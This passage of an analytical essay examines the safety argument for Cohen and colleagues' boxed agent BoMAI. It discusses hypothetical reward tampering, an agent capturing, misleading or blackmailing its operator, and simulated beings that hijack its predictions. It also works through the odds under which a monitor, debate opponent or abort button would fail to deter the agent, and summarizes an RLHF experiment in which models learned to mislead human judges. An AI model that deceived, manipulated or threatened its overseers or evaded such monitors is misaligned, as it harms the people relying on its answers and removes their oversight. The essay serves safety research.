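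The operator types the reward number before the door opens, so it can't depend on what he does outside afterward, whereas the final content of the memory cell can depend on what he does there after reading the agent's text. If a world-model models reward as a particular feature, then maximizing reward in the model is the same as maximizing that feature in the world. In a benign model, reward is a feature that later events outside can't affect, like the typed number, so an agent with such a model expects no extra reward from changing the outside world.

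Every other world-model counts as non-benign, including one whose rewards match nothing recognizable. Cohen and colleagues admit that making the definition fully precise would be an enormous project, and they set aside the question of what a "state of the real world" is. They need only assume that someone could make the definition precise in principle.

### The Space Requirements Assumption

The most important assumption compares the memory use of accurate models. A world-model is "ε-accurate on-policy after episode *i*" if its predictions of the whole future, given the way the agent actually acts, differ from the truth by at most ε. This difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The standard is very demanding, since a model with a small error that recurs in every episode would fail it because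 the error would become obvious over an unlimited future.

The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, with probability 1, every non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy after some episode uses more space than the true world-model μ. The reason to believe this, given above, is that a model of the room and the outside world together needs more memory than a model of the room alone.

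The weak point is a model's off-policy predictions, meaning those about texts the agent never prints. A commenter on the forum described a model that predicts accurately for everything the human mentor might print and for whichever text it rates highest. For any other text, it can return a reward of zero without simulating what would happen. Nothing the agent experiences would contradict this model, and it could steer the agent towards any text that earns at least as much as the mentor's best. Cohen answered that if which texts the model favours depends on their effects on the outside world, his assumption excludes it, and if not, the model is benign.

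That exchange concerned an assumption about wasted computation, which the Space Requirements Assumption has since replaced. A similar shortcut could still save memory if the cases the model skips are the ones that need the most cells. The model might then use less space than μ, which would make the Space Requirements Assumption false. Cohen's reply would not help here, because it relies on the assumption and gives no independent reason to believe it.

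Another objection from the same discussion is that the operator thinks about the future. While deciding what to type, he may imagine what he will do with the answer tomorrow, so a model that predicts him well already contains a rough forecast of his later actions. Cohen granted that, among approximate models, a harmful one could reuse this forecast, but he doubted that the operator would imagine everything in the outside world that matters for predicting later episodes. For memory, the objection suggests that a harmful model may need only a few more cells than a benign one. The assumption would still hold, but β would have to be very small, as in the example with a single extra cell.

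### The Eventual Benignity theorem

The first step towards the theorem is a lemma about memory. Write ν̂ᵢ for the agent's most probable world-model at the start of episode *i*. Then, whatever policy π the agent follows,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu_i)\le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right]=1$$

In words, a severe enough penalty makes it as likely as the designer wishes that, from some episode onward, the agent never again plans with a model that uses more memory than the true one. The proof goes as follows:

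1. Combine all the world-models that need more space than μ into one weighted average.
2. Since μ is the truth, the probability that the data favour this average over μ by a factor of *c* or more, infinitely often, is at most 1/*c*.
3. Choose β small enough that μ starts with more than *c* times the prior weight of the whole group.
4. A member of the group can then keep returning to the top only with a probability below 1/*c*, and *c* can be as large as the designer likes.

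With a head start of more than 1,000 to 1, for example, that probability is below 0.1%. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such likelihood ratios, gives the same bound on the chance that the group ever gets that far ahead. So if β is small enough, the memory part of the argument can hold from the first episode, and the agent has to wait only for its predictions to become accurate.

The Eventual Benignity theorem combines the lemma with the assumption:

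$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu_i \text{ is benign}\right]=1$$

Here πᴮ is BoMAI's policy, including the episodes it hands to the mentor. The proof is by contradiction. By an earlier result of Hutter's, with probability 1 the agent's chosen model is ε-accurate on-policy from some point on. By the lemma, the chosen model also probably never uses more space than μ after some point. If the agent chose a non-benign model after both points, that model would be ε-accurate on-policy, so by the Space Requirements Assumption it would use more space than μ, which contradicts the lemma.

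The episode number *i*₀ exists, but the theorem gives no bound on it, and the operator gets no signal when the agent has passed it. For any particular β, the probability that the agent ever reaches such a point may also be less than 1, by an amount that depends on the true world-model's prior weight, which the designer doesn't know.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. They say all results in computer science depend on this assumption, but it is more awkward here because an agent that believed the stored-reward model would try to tamper with the computer. If the agent once succeeded and then found a 1 in its record where the operator had typed 0.6, that would be strong evidence for the stored-reward model.

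### Evidence from ten simulated environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for empirical support in a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning, as it stood on 3 September 2019. They took the agents that scored above the median and used neural networks, and for each environment they picked the one with the smallest network. They measured its memory by the width of its widest hidden layer, meaning the number of units in it, and measured the environment by how many numbers describe its state. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels. Ten environments remained, with the figures that Cohen and colleagues give here:

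| Environment | Numbers in the state | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Network width tends to grow with the size of the state, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.90. But two of the state sizes look wrong. Both papers list 11 for Walker2d and for Ant, whereas Gym's Walker2d-v1 returns 17 numbers at each step and its Ant-v1 returns 111. With those values the correlation falls only slightly, to about 0.85, but Ant then has by far the largest state in the table, and its network is narrower than the one for LunarLanderContinuous, whose state has only 8 numbers.

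More importantly, these networks aren't world-models. Most of them choose actions or estimate how good an action is, and neither requires predicting what the environment will do next. For example, a thermostat can control the temperature of a very large building with almost no memory. Width also depends on the difficulty of the task and the programmer's choice. The two BipedalWalker tasks have states of the same size, yet the network for one is four times as wide as the network for the other. The leaderboard ranks agents by how well and how quickly they learn, so nobody had much reason to find the smallest network that would work.

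Even a perfect relation between state size and memory would support the assumption only indirectly. The assumption compares two models of the same world that agree on everything the agent has seen but differ in what determines reward. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and present the data mainly to show that the assumption can be tested.

In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues move the evidence from an appendix into its own section but add no data. They state the assumption plainly as the claim that modelling the room and the outside world takes more space than modelling the room alone. They again suggest that a better test would compare environments where the state of one strictly contains the state of the other, but they had still found no existing data of that kind. A closer test would train predictors with limited memory on a simulated room and its surroundings.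 One group would predict the typed reward and another the stored reward, and the experimenter would look for the least memory each group needs to succeed.

### Whether the limit result needs the penalty

The forum discussion was about an earlier prior, which penalized computation time instead of space. Some of the objections still apply because they concern the form of the result, which has not changed.

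Commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano argued that Cohen could get his limit result without treating memory specially. Whenever the agent's chosen model and the intended model make different predictions about something that then happens, the chosen model tends to lose weight. Acting on an incentive to corrupt the memory tests such a difference, so the agent can do it only finitely many times.

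With the numbers used earlier, suppose the stored-reward model starts with a million-to-one lead and the agent asks the operator for the favour. The stored-reward model assigns a 50% chance to the record showing 1, and the typed-reward model assigns a 100% chance to it showing 0.6. Each time the favour fails and the record shows 0.6, the stored-reward model's lead halves, so 20 failed attempts eliminate it.

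Cohen replied that the two models are identical as long as the agent never tries to have the memory altered, so the evidence can't favour either one. Christiano answered that it then doesn't matter which model leads, because both imply the same behaviour. Cohen accepted the argument and explained that he had wanted a result that doesn't depend on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. In Christiano's version, the agent learns by trial and error that tampering isn't worthwhile, whereas in Cohen's, its predictions about tampering become correct without anyone testing them.

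This difference matters, because an agent that has to try to corrupt its operator 20 times before it learns better is hardly safe. But Christiano also argued that Cohen's theorem, which allows any finite number of tampering attempts, is weaker than his intuition that the agent never has a reason to try. He doubted that the treatment of memory achieves this stronger aim, because many other things could cause the same kind of trouble. He added that safety in the limit is easier to get than Cohen made it sound, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then.

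Cohen replied that even if there are other kinds of harmful models, his proof handles them in the same way, without requiring the agent to test them. The space version of the proof covers every non-benign model that is accurate enough. But it covers them by assumption, so Christiano's doubt now applies to whether the Space Requirements Assumption is true.

### Harmful hypotheses before the limit

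Other objections concerned what the agent might believe at a finite time, where Christiano showed that the original prior gave strange results. He supposed that simulating the relevant physics for one episode takes at least 10¹⁵ steps. Even with β just below 0.999, the penalty for slowness is then at least *e* to the power 10¹². A rival hypothesis could precompute the predictions for the first *N* episodes, for every sequence of actions, and store them in a lookup table. Its description would be only slightly longer, and the prior didn't penalize the time spent preparing the table.

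Christiano estimated that the penalty would begin to favour the intended physics only when *N* exceeded the busy beaver function at 10¹². That function grows faster than any function a computer program can calculate. Cohen agreed that the problem before the limit was worse than he had noticed.

The space penalty seems to deal with this particular trick. A world-model can still prepare a table between episodes, but the table has to fit on the short tape to be useful during an episode. With 1,000 possible texts at each of ten steps, the table would need 10³⁰ entries.

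Wei Dai raised a more exotic possibility, which won the largest of Cohen's prizes. A world-model could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might discover that somebody is using their universe to make predictions. They could then predict the operator accurately for a long time to gain influence, and at a time they choose, make a prediction that gets BoMAI to print a text that serves their own ends, for example by taking over the operator's mind and then the world. The description of such a universe might be short, because it needs only the simple starting rules and not the methods that the beings later invent.

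Cohen replied that any method the beings use to predict the operator is also available as a world-model on its own. That model would be faster because it leaves out the beings and their plot. Dai answered that this model might also have a much longer description, and that with β close to 1, the difference in speed would hardly matter. Christiano supported Dai with the example of a scientist who discovers the laws of physics and then designs fast approximations to them. The approximations take many bits to write down directly, but a hypothesis that amounts to "do science" can be short and still produce them.

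Cohen's other defence was that BoMAI uses a single world-model. If the agent averaged over many, a group of such hypotheses with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight might steer it, but only the top-ranked hypothesis influences BoMAI. Even so, when Christiano asked whether hypotheses of this kind would dominate the original prior at some finite time, Cohen put the chance at perhaps one in five, which he considered very high, and conceded the point.

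A severe enough penalty would exclude the beings, but it might exclude useful models too. With an extremely small β, the leading model would just copy random bits, and the agent would be harmless but useless. Cohen suggested starting there and raising β. Dai pointed out that nobody knows whether any values are both safe and useful, or how wide their range is, so the designer could overshoot. Cohen then proposed keeping β at a safe value and excluding every world-model that uses less than a minimum amount of computation per episode. The designer would raise that minimum until the agent reached human level, though Cohen said he needed to think more carefully about what would happen.

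These exchanges were about computation time, but the space penalty doesn't obviously make Dai's case less likely. It applies only to memory used during an episode. Between episodes, a world-model has unlimited space and time, so the simulated beings could run without penalty, prepare a compact program for the next episode, and leave it on the short tape. If that program needed fewer cells than an honest simulation of the room, the space penalty would favor it. The Space Requirements Assumption would exclude such a model once it was accurate enough, but relying on it here again assumes the conclusion, in a case where the intuition behind the assumption is weak.

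### What the agent might do in the meantime

A commenter asked Cohen for a concrete bound on how long the agent takes to become benign. Cohen pointed to an appendix of the 2019 draft as the nearest thing to an answer and said he hadn't yet thought it through very carefully. Neither published paper contains such a bound, and for the early period Cohen and colleagues offer only what they call informal claims.

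They expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens. The mentor could demonstrate this many times during her episodes. They expect the agent to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. An agent that believes it gets no reward after the door opens has no use for such plans, however well informed it later becomes.

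This is plausible for an agent that thinks of reward as something the operator hands over. But the demonstrations don't distinguish the typed-reward model from the stored-reward model. When the operator leaves early and nobody alters the memory, both models predict zeros for the remaining steps. The stored-reward model differs only in predicting that somebody could replace those zeros later. The mentor can't test that prediction by opening the door, only by having someone tamper with the computer.

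Cohen also considered having the mentor act in every episode for a fixed initial period. In the 2019 version, this would have given the agent time to reject models like the stored-reward model, but not to learn to predict the results of its own policy accurately, because a longer initial period delays that stage as well. For some time afterwards, the agent might still plan with a non-benign model, though only an inaccurate one. Cohen said that the agent in that interval "has to be confused to be dangerous", and he compared it to a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that the agent would plausibly consider most likely in that interval, but he gave this little weight because he had taken so long to notice the problem with the memory cell.

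## Checking how the agent can influence the operator during an episode

Even if the agent has settled on a benign world-model and expects to gain nothing outside the room, it still spends a whole episode talking to the operator and gets more reward if he types higher numbers.

### Why the safety theorem doesn't cover the operator

A world-model is benign if its rewards match something real that doesn't depend on events outside the room caused by the same episode's actions. The number the operator types meets that condition however he comes to type it. If a text at step 10 hypnotizes him and he types 1 at every later step, everything that leads from the text to his typing happens inside the room. A model that predicts this is benign, and an agent planning with it satisfies the Eventual Benignity theorem. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen agreed that there is "no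 guarantee about what happens to the operator".

The space penalty doesn't protect him either, because any accurate model has to represent the operator, including whatever would make him generous.

It is less clear whether the agent would find such a text. Its predictions become accurate for the texts that it and the mentor print, and the mentor presumably won't demonstrate hypnosis, so the agent would have to infer from ordinary conversation that hypnosis would work. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be very good at such inference. They speculate that it would earn far more reward than any person could, because people learn far less from their observations than they could. In their example, if the operator supplies enough relevant data, the agent can predict the effects of cancer treatments even if the mentor knows little about cancer. But the operator types every observation the agent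 receives, so the agent has at least as much data about him as about cancer. If it could learn to predict the effects of cancer treatments, it could probably learn to predict his responses too.

### Correct answers, convincing answers and capture

The agent can earn a high reward by giving a correct answer that the operator recognizes as correct, or by giving an answer that convinces him, whether or not it is correct. It can also capture him, which here means changing how he judges so that he gives high rewards to almost anything. An operator who has accepted a convincing mistake still has his old standards and would lower the reward if somebody pointed out the mistake, while a captured operator might not care. The boundary between convincing and capturing him is blurred, since a long run of convincing answers could gradually change his standards.

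On the forum, Paul Christiano said the main problem with the design's usefulness is that it produces answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. Cohen and colleagues concede this in their paper. The agent has an incentive to be convincing, and being correct helps it only as far as the operator can recognize a correct answer.

An operator who is usually right can still do badly against an agent that chooses its errors. Suppose he would accept a typical wrong answer only 5% of the time, and the agent considers 100 wrong answers. If his mistakes about them are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that he would accept at least one. Suppose also that he would accept the correct answer only 80% of the time, because the explanation is hard to follow. An agent that can predict his reactions prints the wrong answer that he is sure to accept. (Independence is generous to the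 agent here, because one piece of knowledge may let him reject many wrong answers at once.)

The agent needs to predict what the operator will type before the door opens, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. If the operator can't tell a good cancer drug from a merely plausible one before then, the difference has no effect on the agent's reward.

One response is to ask the agent for criticism. Cohen and colleagues imagine a team of operators who have found a fault in an earlier answer and spend an episode hearing a new proposal. In the next episode they ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail, which should help them judge the next proposal. Wei Dai pointed out on the forum that the agent also optimizes the criticism to sound good, so the team would need a criticism of the criticism, and so on, and would have to search a tree of arguments by hand. With ten plausible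 replies to every argument, the sixth level of the tree has a million arguments. Cohen agreed that the search was exponential, but he expected an operator to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than at dismissing good reasoning, until correct reasoning became the agent's easiest way to convince him. Dai thought the operator might instead have many blind spots, which the exercise would end up exploring.

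Cohen's original idea for the whole project would tie the reward to the truth more directly. As in the variant that scores the operator's forecasts, the agent's reward depends on how accurate the operator's prediction turns out to be. The operator receives a randomly chosen question only after reading the agent's answer. Because the agent doesn't know which question will come up, it can't just dictate a number and has to leave him better informed. The agent also plans as though its answer can't affect the event's outcome, which is meant to keep it from trying to make the prediction come true.

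Cohen saw two problems with this. First, if the questions ask whether various compounds will work as drugs, the agent can tell the operator to say no every time, because most don't. Suppose 5% of them work and the score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. An operator who always says 50% scores −0.69 on average, and one who always says 5% scores −0.20, so one sentence of advice gives him about 71% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would. Cohen hoped that a better scoring rule would fix this. Second, an agent asked about cancer might answer that the operator has larger gaps in his knowledge of economics, and teach him that instead. Choosing prediction questions related to the operator's own question might help, though Cohen expressed little confidence in the approach as a whole.

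### An experiment with timed judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a system better at convincing people of wrong answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and then train the first to get high ratings from the second.

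The researchers used two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set averaging 34. They sampled 250 questions per task and had people judge the model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own test cases.

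The reading task had two versions. In one, the reward came from a model that imitated people's ratings of arguments on that task, and in the other, it came from a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
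| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, the judges were wrong more often than chance, even though they had a financial incentive to be right. A correct verdict on the reading task paid $3 and a wrong one paid $1.50.

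The programming result shows most clearly how this can happen. In a pilot study, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest tests in the set. The model learned to write programs that passed the judges' tests but failed on harder inputs. Its programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. On the reading task, the model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers.

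This is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce convincing errors without anybody asking for them. It isn't evidence of capture, because each judge saw a given question only once and couldn't reply to the answer, and the experiment didn't measure whether the judges' standards changed afterwards.

It also provides little evidence about how often BoMAI would mislead its operator. These models were trained against a stand-in for human judgement and could not adapt to the individual reader. BoMAI plans over many exchanges using its prediction of the actual operator, and it has a record of everything he has typed before. But an expert operator with several hours may catch mistakes that a reader with three minutes would miss. The researchers didn't compare different time limits, so their results don't show how much the extra hours would help. Their models, at about 7 billion parameters,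 are also small and old by now, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current systems.

### How likely capture is

Cohen asked Dai how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the agent's best way to get the maximum reward in the basic setup. Dai put the probability above 0.9 if the episode has enough exchanges and the messages can be long enough. He was less worried about hypnosis itself than about the agent persuading the operator of a worldview in which the operator ought to be very generous to it. He also suggested that the agent might give a series of answers that feel extremely insightful and keep prompting further questions.

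Another commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that a powerful enough agent would hack the operator whenever it expected a reward below 1, and so would never solve a problem harder than hacking him. Cohen answered that he expected hacking the operator to be "pretty hard" compared with other tasks. He added that if it turned out to be easy, the designers could change the setup until it was hard, since such a mistake would not be an existential risk.

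Neither Dai's number nor Cohen's expectation is based on data. For BoMAI as Cohen and colleagues define it, Dai's view seems more plausible, because the difficulty of finding a text that captures the operator matters less than it would for a real system. BoMAI compares every possible policy for the episode before it acts, and its definition ignores the computation this would take. If some sequence of texts within the length limit would capture the operator, and BoMAI's world-model predicts this, then finding that sequence is no harder than finding a good answer. Cohen's expectation is more plausible for a practical system that finds its texts by trial and error, since it might find honest ways to earn reward long before it found a text that changes how a person thinks.

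The commenter's conclusion also depends on how the operator gives out rewards. If he types 1 whenever an answer is good enough, an agent that can produce such answers has nothing to gain from capturing him. If he types 0.7 for the same answers to leave room for better ones, capturing him could gain the agent as much as 0.3 per step. Generous rewards weaken the incentive to capture the operator, but he can no longer use them to show the agent that one good answer is better than another. They also don't help on problems where the agent has no good answer, because it would get a low reward without capturing him.

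### Shorter episodes and messages

Dai suggested limiting the number of exchanges and the length of each message. Tightening such a limit can't make capture easier within one episode, because the agent could print the same messages under a looser limit. With ten messages of 1,000 characters each, for example, the operator reads fewer than 2,000 words in a session, which gives the agent little opportunity to change his view of the world.

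A short episode limits how much the agent can write, which restricts honest work, such as a cancer research agenda, as much as manipulation. Nobody knows which needs more words. A short flattering message may be enough to manipulate some people, whereas a correct proof can't always be shortened. If a short episode also gives the operator less time to check the answer, the limit could reduce the risk of capture but raise the risk that he misses a convincing mistake.

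The limit on what the agent can print also doesn't restrict what it knows. After 1,000 short episodes with the same operator, it can draw on a long record of which phrases were followed by high rewards when choosing its next ten messages. It has no reason to groom him across episodes, but any changes that earlier episodes made to his opinions remain when he starts the next one. Changing operators would help with both problems, though much of what the agent has learned about people would still apply to the new operator.

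### A second person in the room

Cohen proposed dividing the room in half. An operator talks to the agent while a second person, the monitor, watches him for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate with her. The only thing she can do is end the episode immediately. In another comment, he described a stronger version in which the monitor can set the rewards for the whole episode to 0 if she sees anything suspicious.

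A monitor who can cancel all the agent's reward deters it more than one who can only end the episode. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 70. An attempt at capture earns 0.5 at each of the first 40 steps and 1 at each of the remaining 60, for a total of 80. If the monitor notices the attempt, she does so at step 70. If she can only end the episode, the agent keeps the 50 it has already earned, so the attempt has a higher expected reward than honest work unless she would notice at least a third of the time. If she can cancel all the reward, the attempt has a higher expected reward only if she would notice less than 12.5% of the time.

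False alarms weaken this deterrent. A researcher who has just read a real breakthrough may look a lot like one the agent has manipulated. If the monitor also cancels 10% of honest sessions, honest work earns an average reward of 63, and an attempt at manipulation earns more on average as long as her chance of noticing it is below about 21%. A monitor who cancels sessions more readily catches more attempts but also lowers the average reward for honest work.

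The observer is more likely to notice hypnosis than the influence Dai had in mind, because an operator who has slowly come to believe that the agent deserves high rewards looks like a satisfied user from her side of the partition. She could judge better if she read the text, but then the agent could influence her directly. Even if she doesn't read it, her decision affects the reward, so the agent has a control incentive on her and can influence her through the operator by advising him to sit still and look bored. The safety theorem doesn't cover her any more than it covers the operator, because she is inside the room too.

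The monitor also has to decide before the door opens. If a committee could review the transcript the following week and cancel the rewards, the agent would have a reason to influence the committee, and therefore the outside world. The computer would have to hold back the rewards until the last step, and the monitor would have to decide by then. This rules out the most natural check on a suspicious answer, which is to show it to people outside the room who have not spoken to the agent.

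Replacing the operator with software would avoid the risk of persuasion, but the software would need to recognize misleading answers. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. But it did no better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

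### An opposing agent

In the boxed debate, a second agent earns a reward for defeating the first. Cohen first suggested two copies of BoMAI, with the second receiving 1 minus the first one's reward. Dai objected that each copy would have to simulate the other, which is impossible. Cohen then suggested that each debater could treat the room as responding to both debaters' actions, and plan as though its opponent will always choose the action that is worst for it. He thought this might keep the operator from becoming devoted to one agent, because a capable opponent would be working against that agent.

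Dai asked what the judge should do when a debater that is about to lose claims that its opponent is trying to take over his mind, and tells him to stop reading. He risks being taken over if he keeps reading, but if he stops, he can't hear the opponent's defence, and the accusation may itself be part of an attempt to manipulate him.

Cohen proposed that in this case the judge stop reading the accused debater and decide the winner by chance, giving the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai answered that this rewards attacks. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning an even debate, and one debater tries an attack that would work 90% of the time. Its opponent's best response is to accuse it, but the attacker still wins 75% of the time. Dai thought the debate could turn into a race to take over the judge first.

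Changing the 25% doesn't solve the problem. If the accuser's chance of winning were 50%, an attack would no longer give better odds than an even debate, but every debater that expected to lose would make an accusation. At 5%, few debaters would accuse falsely, but an attack could win up to 95% of the time.

Cohen also suggested requiring the accuser to explain what is wrong with its opponent's text while the judge keeps reading both. This works if mystifying a judge is harder than exposing an opponent's attempt to do so, which Cohen took to be the main claim of the original debate proposal. Dai compared the worry to a software flaw that lets an attacker take control with a single malformed message. If people have any weakness of this kind, one debater can take control of the judge before the other can explain anything. Dai couldn't find an argument in the debate paper for the assumption that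 exposing such attempts is easier, and Cohen said he didn't have much to add.

The assumption is more plausible for a bad argument than for capture. A person who has heard a fallacy can usually still follow an explanation of it, so an opposing agent may be very effective against answers that merely convince. It helps against capture only if it can speak while the judge is still willing to listen.

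### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues treat blackmail as a more serious concern than deception. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would also have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards. They give two reasons for not considering this extremely dangerous:

- The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator after he leaves, knowingly or not, so he can avoid the threatened outcome by doing nothing there. A credible threat is therefore hard to make.
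- A threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat available to the agent.

The first reply works for an operator who is calm, trusts his self-control and faces a harm that depends on what he does next. An operator who believes the threat may not meet these conditions. If the agent has persuaded him that its text planted an impulse in him, he won't trust himself to do nothing. If it tells him that a drug from an earlier session is about to poison people, and that it will explain the fault only in return for high rewards, staying at home won't help them. The claim may be a bluff, and the agent had no incentive to plant a fault in the earlier session, but the operator can't check the claim before the door opens.

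The operator isn't quite the agent's only route to the outside world, because the mentor reads the record of past sessions. The agent could print a false confession in the operator's name and offer to retract it. Even if the operator then left and did nothing, someone else would still read it. The operators could agree in advance to disregard such entries, but the threat could still work if it worries the operator while he is in the room.

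The main weakness of the first reply is that it shows only that the agent would have trouble carrying out a threat, whereas the agent just needs the operator to believe the threat until he has typed the last reward. He loses little by typing a false number. If a wasted session costs $1,000 and the threatened harm would cost $10 million, giving in looks worthwhile to him once he thinks the threat has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. The second reply makes the worst threats less likely, but a modest, believable threat can corrupt the reward just as well.

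The operator gains little by giving in, though. He types the last reward after reading the agent's last text, so the agent can only keep its promise before he has entered all the rewards. Once they are in, the agent gains nothing from having helped him.

The operator's better defence is to press the button at the first threat, which sets the remaining rewards to 0. If honest work earns 0.7 per step and a successful threat earns 1, a threat raises the agent's expected reward only if he would give in more than 70% of the time. An agent that correctly predicts he will press the button would not threaten him. But its predictions about threats may be wrong until it has tried one, and the operator has to press the button while he is frightened by that first threat. If he gives in, agents in later episodes will learn from the record that a threat worked.

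## Checking what the operator carries out of the room

When the door opens, the operator leaves with any changes the session made to his opinions. BoMAI has no incentive to affect what happens after that, but it still can. A side effect on the operator is a lasting change in him that the agent causes but does not benefit from once the episode ends.

### Effects that the agent has no reason to cause

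Suppose that in episode 12 a cancer researcher asks for a research agenda, and the agent first convinces him that its judgement is better than his field's, because this raises the rewards he gives from 0.7 to 0.9 per step. After he leaves, he tells two colleagues about it. One of them is the operator in episode 13, and she gives 0.8 for work that she would have given 0.7 the week before. The other sits on a funding committee and approves a project that he would otherwise have questioned. The agent did not plan these effects on his colleagues, and it would have printed the same texts if the researcher had been going to have no contact with anyone afterwards.

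The rewards are now a worse measure of the agent's work. The scores in episode 13 go up even though the work is no better. Anybody who wants an independent opinion on the agenda also has fewer experts to ask, because two of them have already heard an enthusiastic account of it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "manipulable" if deliberate action on it can easily do harm, and "stable" if action not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Their example is a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes that thing safe only if it is also stable. They suggest that a person's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced from many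 directions.

The operator fits this picture badly. He hears from only one source for the whole episode, and competing influences return only after he leaves. The agent also has a reason to change his opinions for as long as the episode lasts, and only the later consequences are accidental. The opinions he leaves with may be the result of very skilful pressure.

### Whether a persuasive worldview would spread

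Wei Dai's version of this worry is that an operator who has accepted a worldview that favours the agent may want to share it with others. It won one of the prizes under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which lists it as "a plausible dangerous side-effect".

Cohen thought it plausible that the agent's search for reward would favour texts that make the operator devoted to it. But he pointed out that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world or cause an extinction, and that the agent has no incentive to teach the operator how. Dai answered that he was concerned instead about bad but extremely persuasive ideas that permanently limit what humanity can achieve. For example, a good future might require whoever controls most of the universe to have correctly solved certain moral and philosophical problems, and the wrong ideas could prevent that.

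They agreed that a superintelligence that set out to spread such an idea would probably succeed. They disagreed about how likely this is to happen by accident, when the agent is only trying to win over one person in a closed room. Cohen's default answer was that surprising things happen under optimization pressure and not otherwise. He also suggested that history might help to judge how surprising the outcome would be, but he didn't think Christianity was either contagious enough or harmful enough to count as an example.

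His default works well when what the agent optimizes is unrelated to what does the harm. Suppose the agent chooses the most persuasive of a million texts, and that both persuasiveness and the tendency to spread follow a bell curve across those texts. The chosen text will be almost 5 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness. If the two traits are unrelated, its expected tendency to spread is only average. If their correlation is 0.5, its expected tendency to spread is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, higher than that of 99% of the texts, even though the agent selected only for persuasiveness.

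There are reasons to expect some correlation. A clear, moving argument that survives an expert's objections will probably work on his colleagues too, and people who believe they have found a source of great insight usually want to tell somebody. On the other hand, the agent fits its text to one operator, using its record of what he has rewarded before, and what persuades him may not persuade his colleagues. The agent's reward also depends on his staying convinced only until he types the last reward, so a belief that lasts longer earns it nothing more.

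Even an unusually contagious idea may not get far. If each person who accepts it convinces 0.5 others on average, one operator leads to 2 believers in total, including himself. If each convinces 0.9 others, the total is 10. If the average is above 1, the idea can keep spreading until nobody is left to convince. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to this average, which nobody has measured for texts of this kind.

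People invent persuasive worldviews all the time and few of them spread widely, which gives Cohen some support. But that record covers only human inventors, and Cohen himself said that a generally intelligent agent would probably cause mental states in humans that have never existed before. He compared this worry to the question of whether a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and thought people were right to ask in both cases. Physicists could answer their question by calculation before the first bomb test, but nobody knows how to do the corresponding calculation for an idea. Cohen's default seems strong against extinction, which would be a very odd by-product of pleasing a cancer researcher. It is weaker against Dai's harm, since it wouldn't be odd for a mistaken idea to gain a large following.

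### Useful answers leave in the same way

Removing all side effects would make the agent useless. Cohen told Dai that "these side effects are the only reason it's useful". A research agenda, for example, helps patients only if the researcher leaves the room and acts on it, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on whether he does.

This makes Cohen's default somewhat harder to defend. He acknowledged that the case for the design assumes that technological progress outside accompanies the operator's satisfaction inside. So the design is useful only if optimizing for satisfaction has at least one large effect that the agent isn't aiming at. If medical progress can accompany satisfaction, other things might too. Cohen accepted that his default was no reason to dismiss either progress or long-term devotion.

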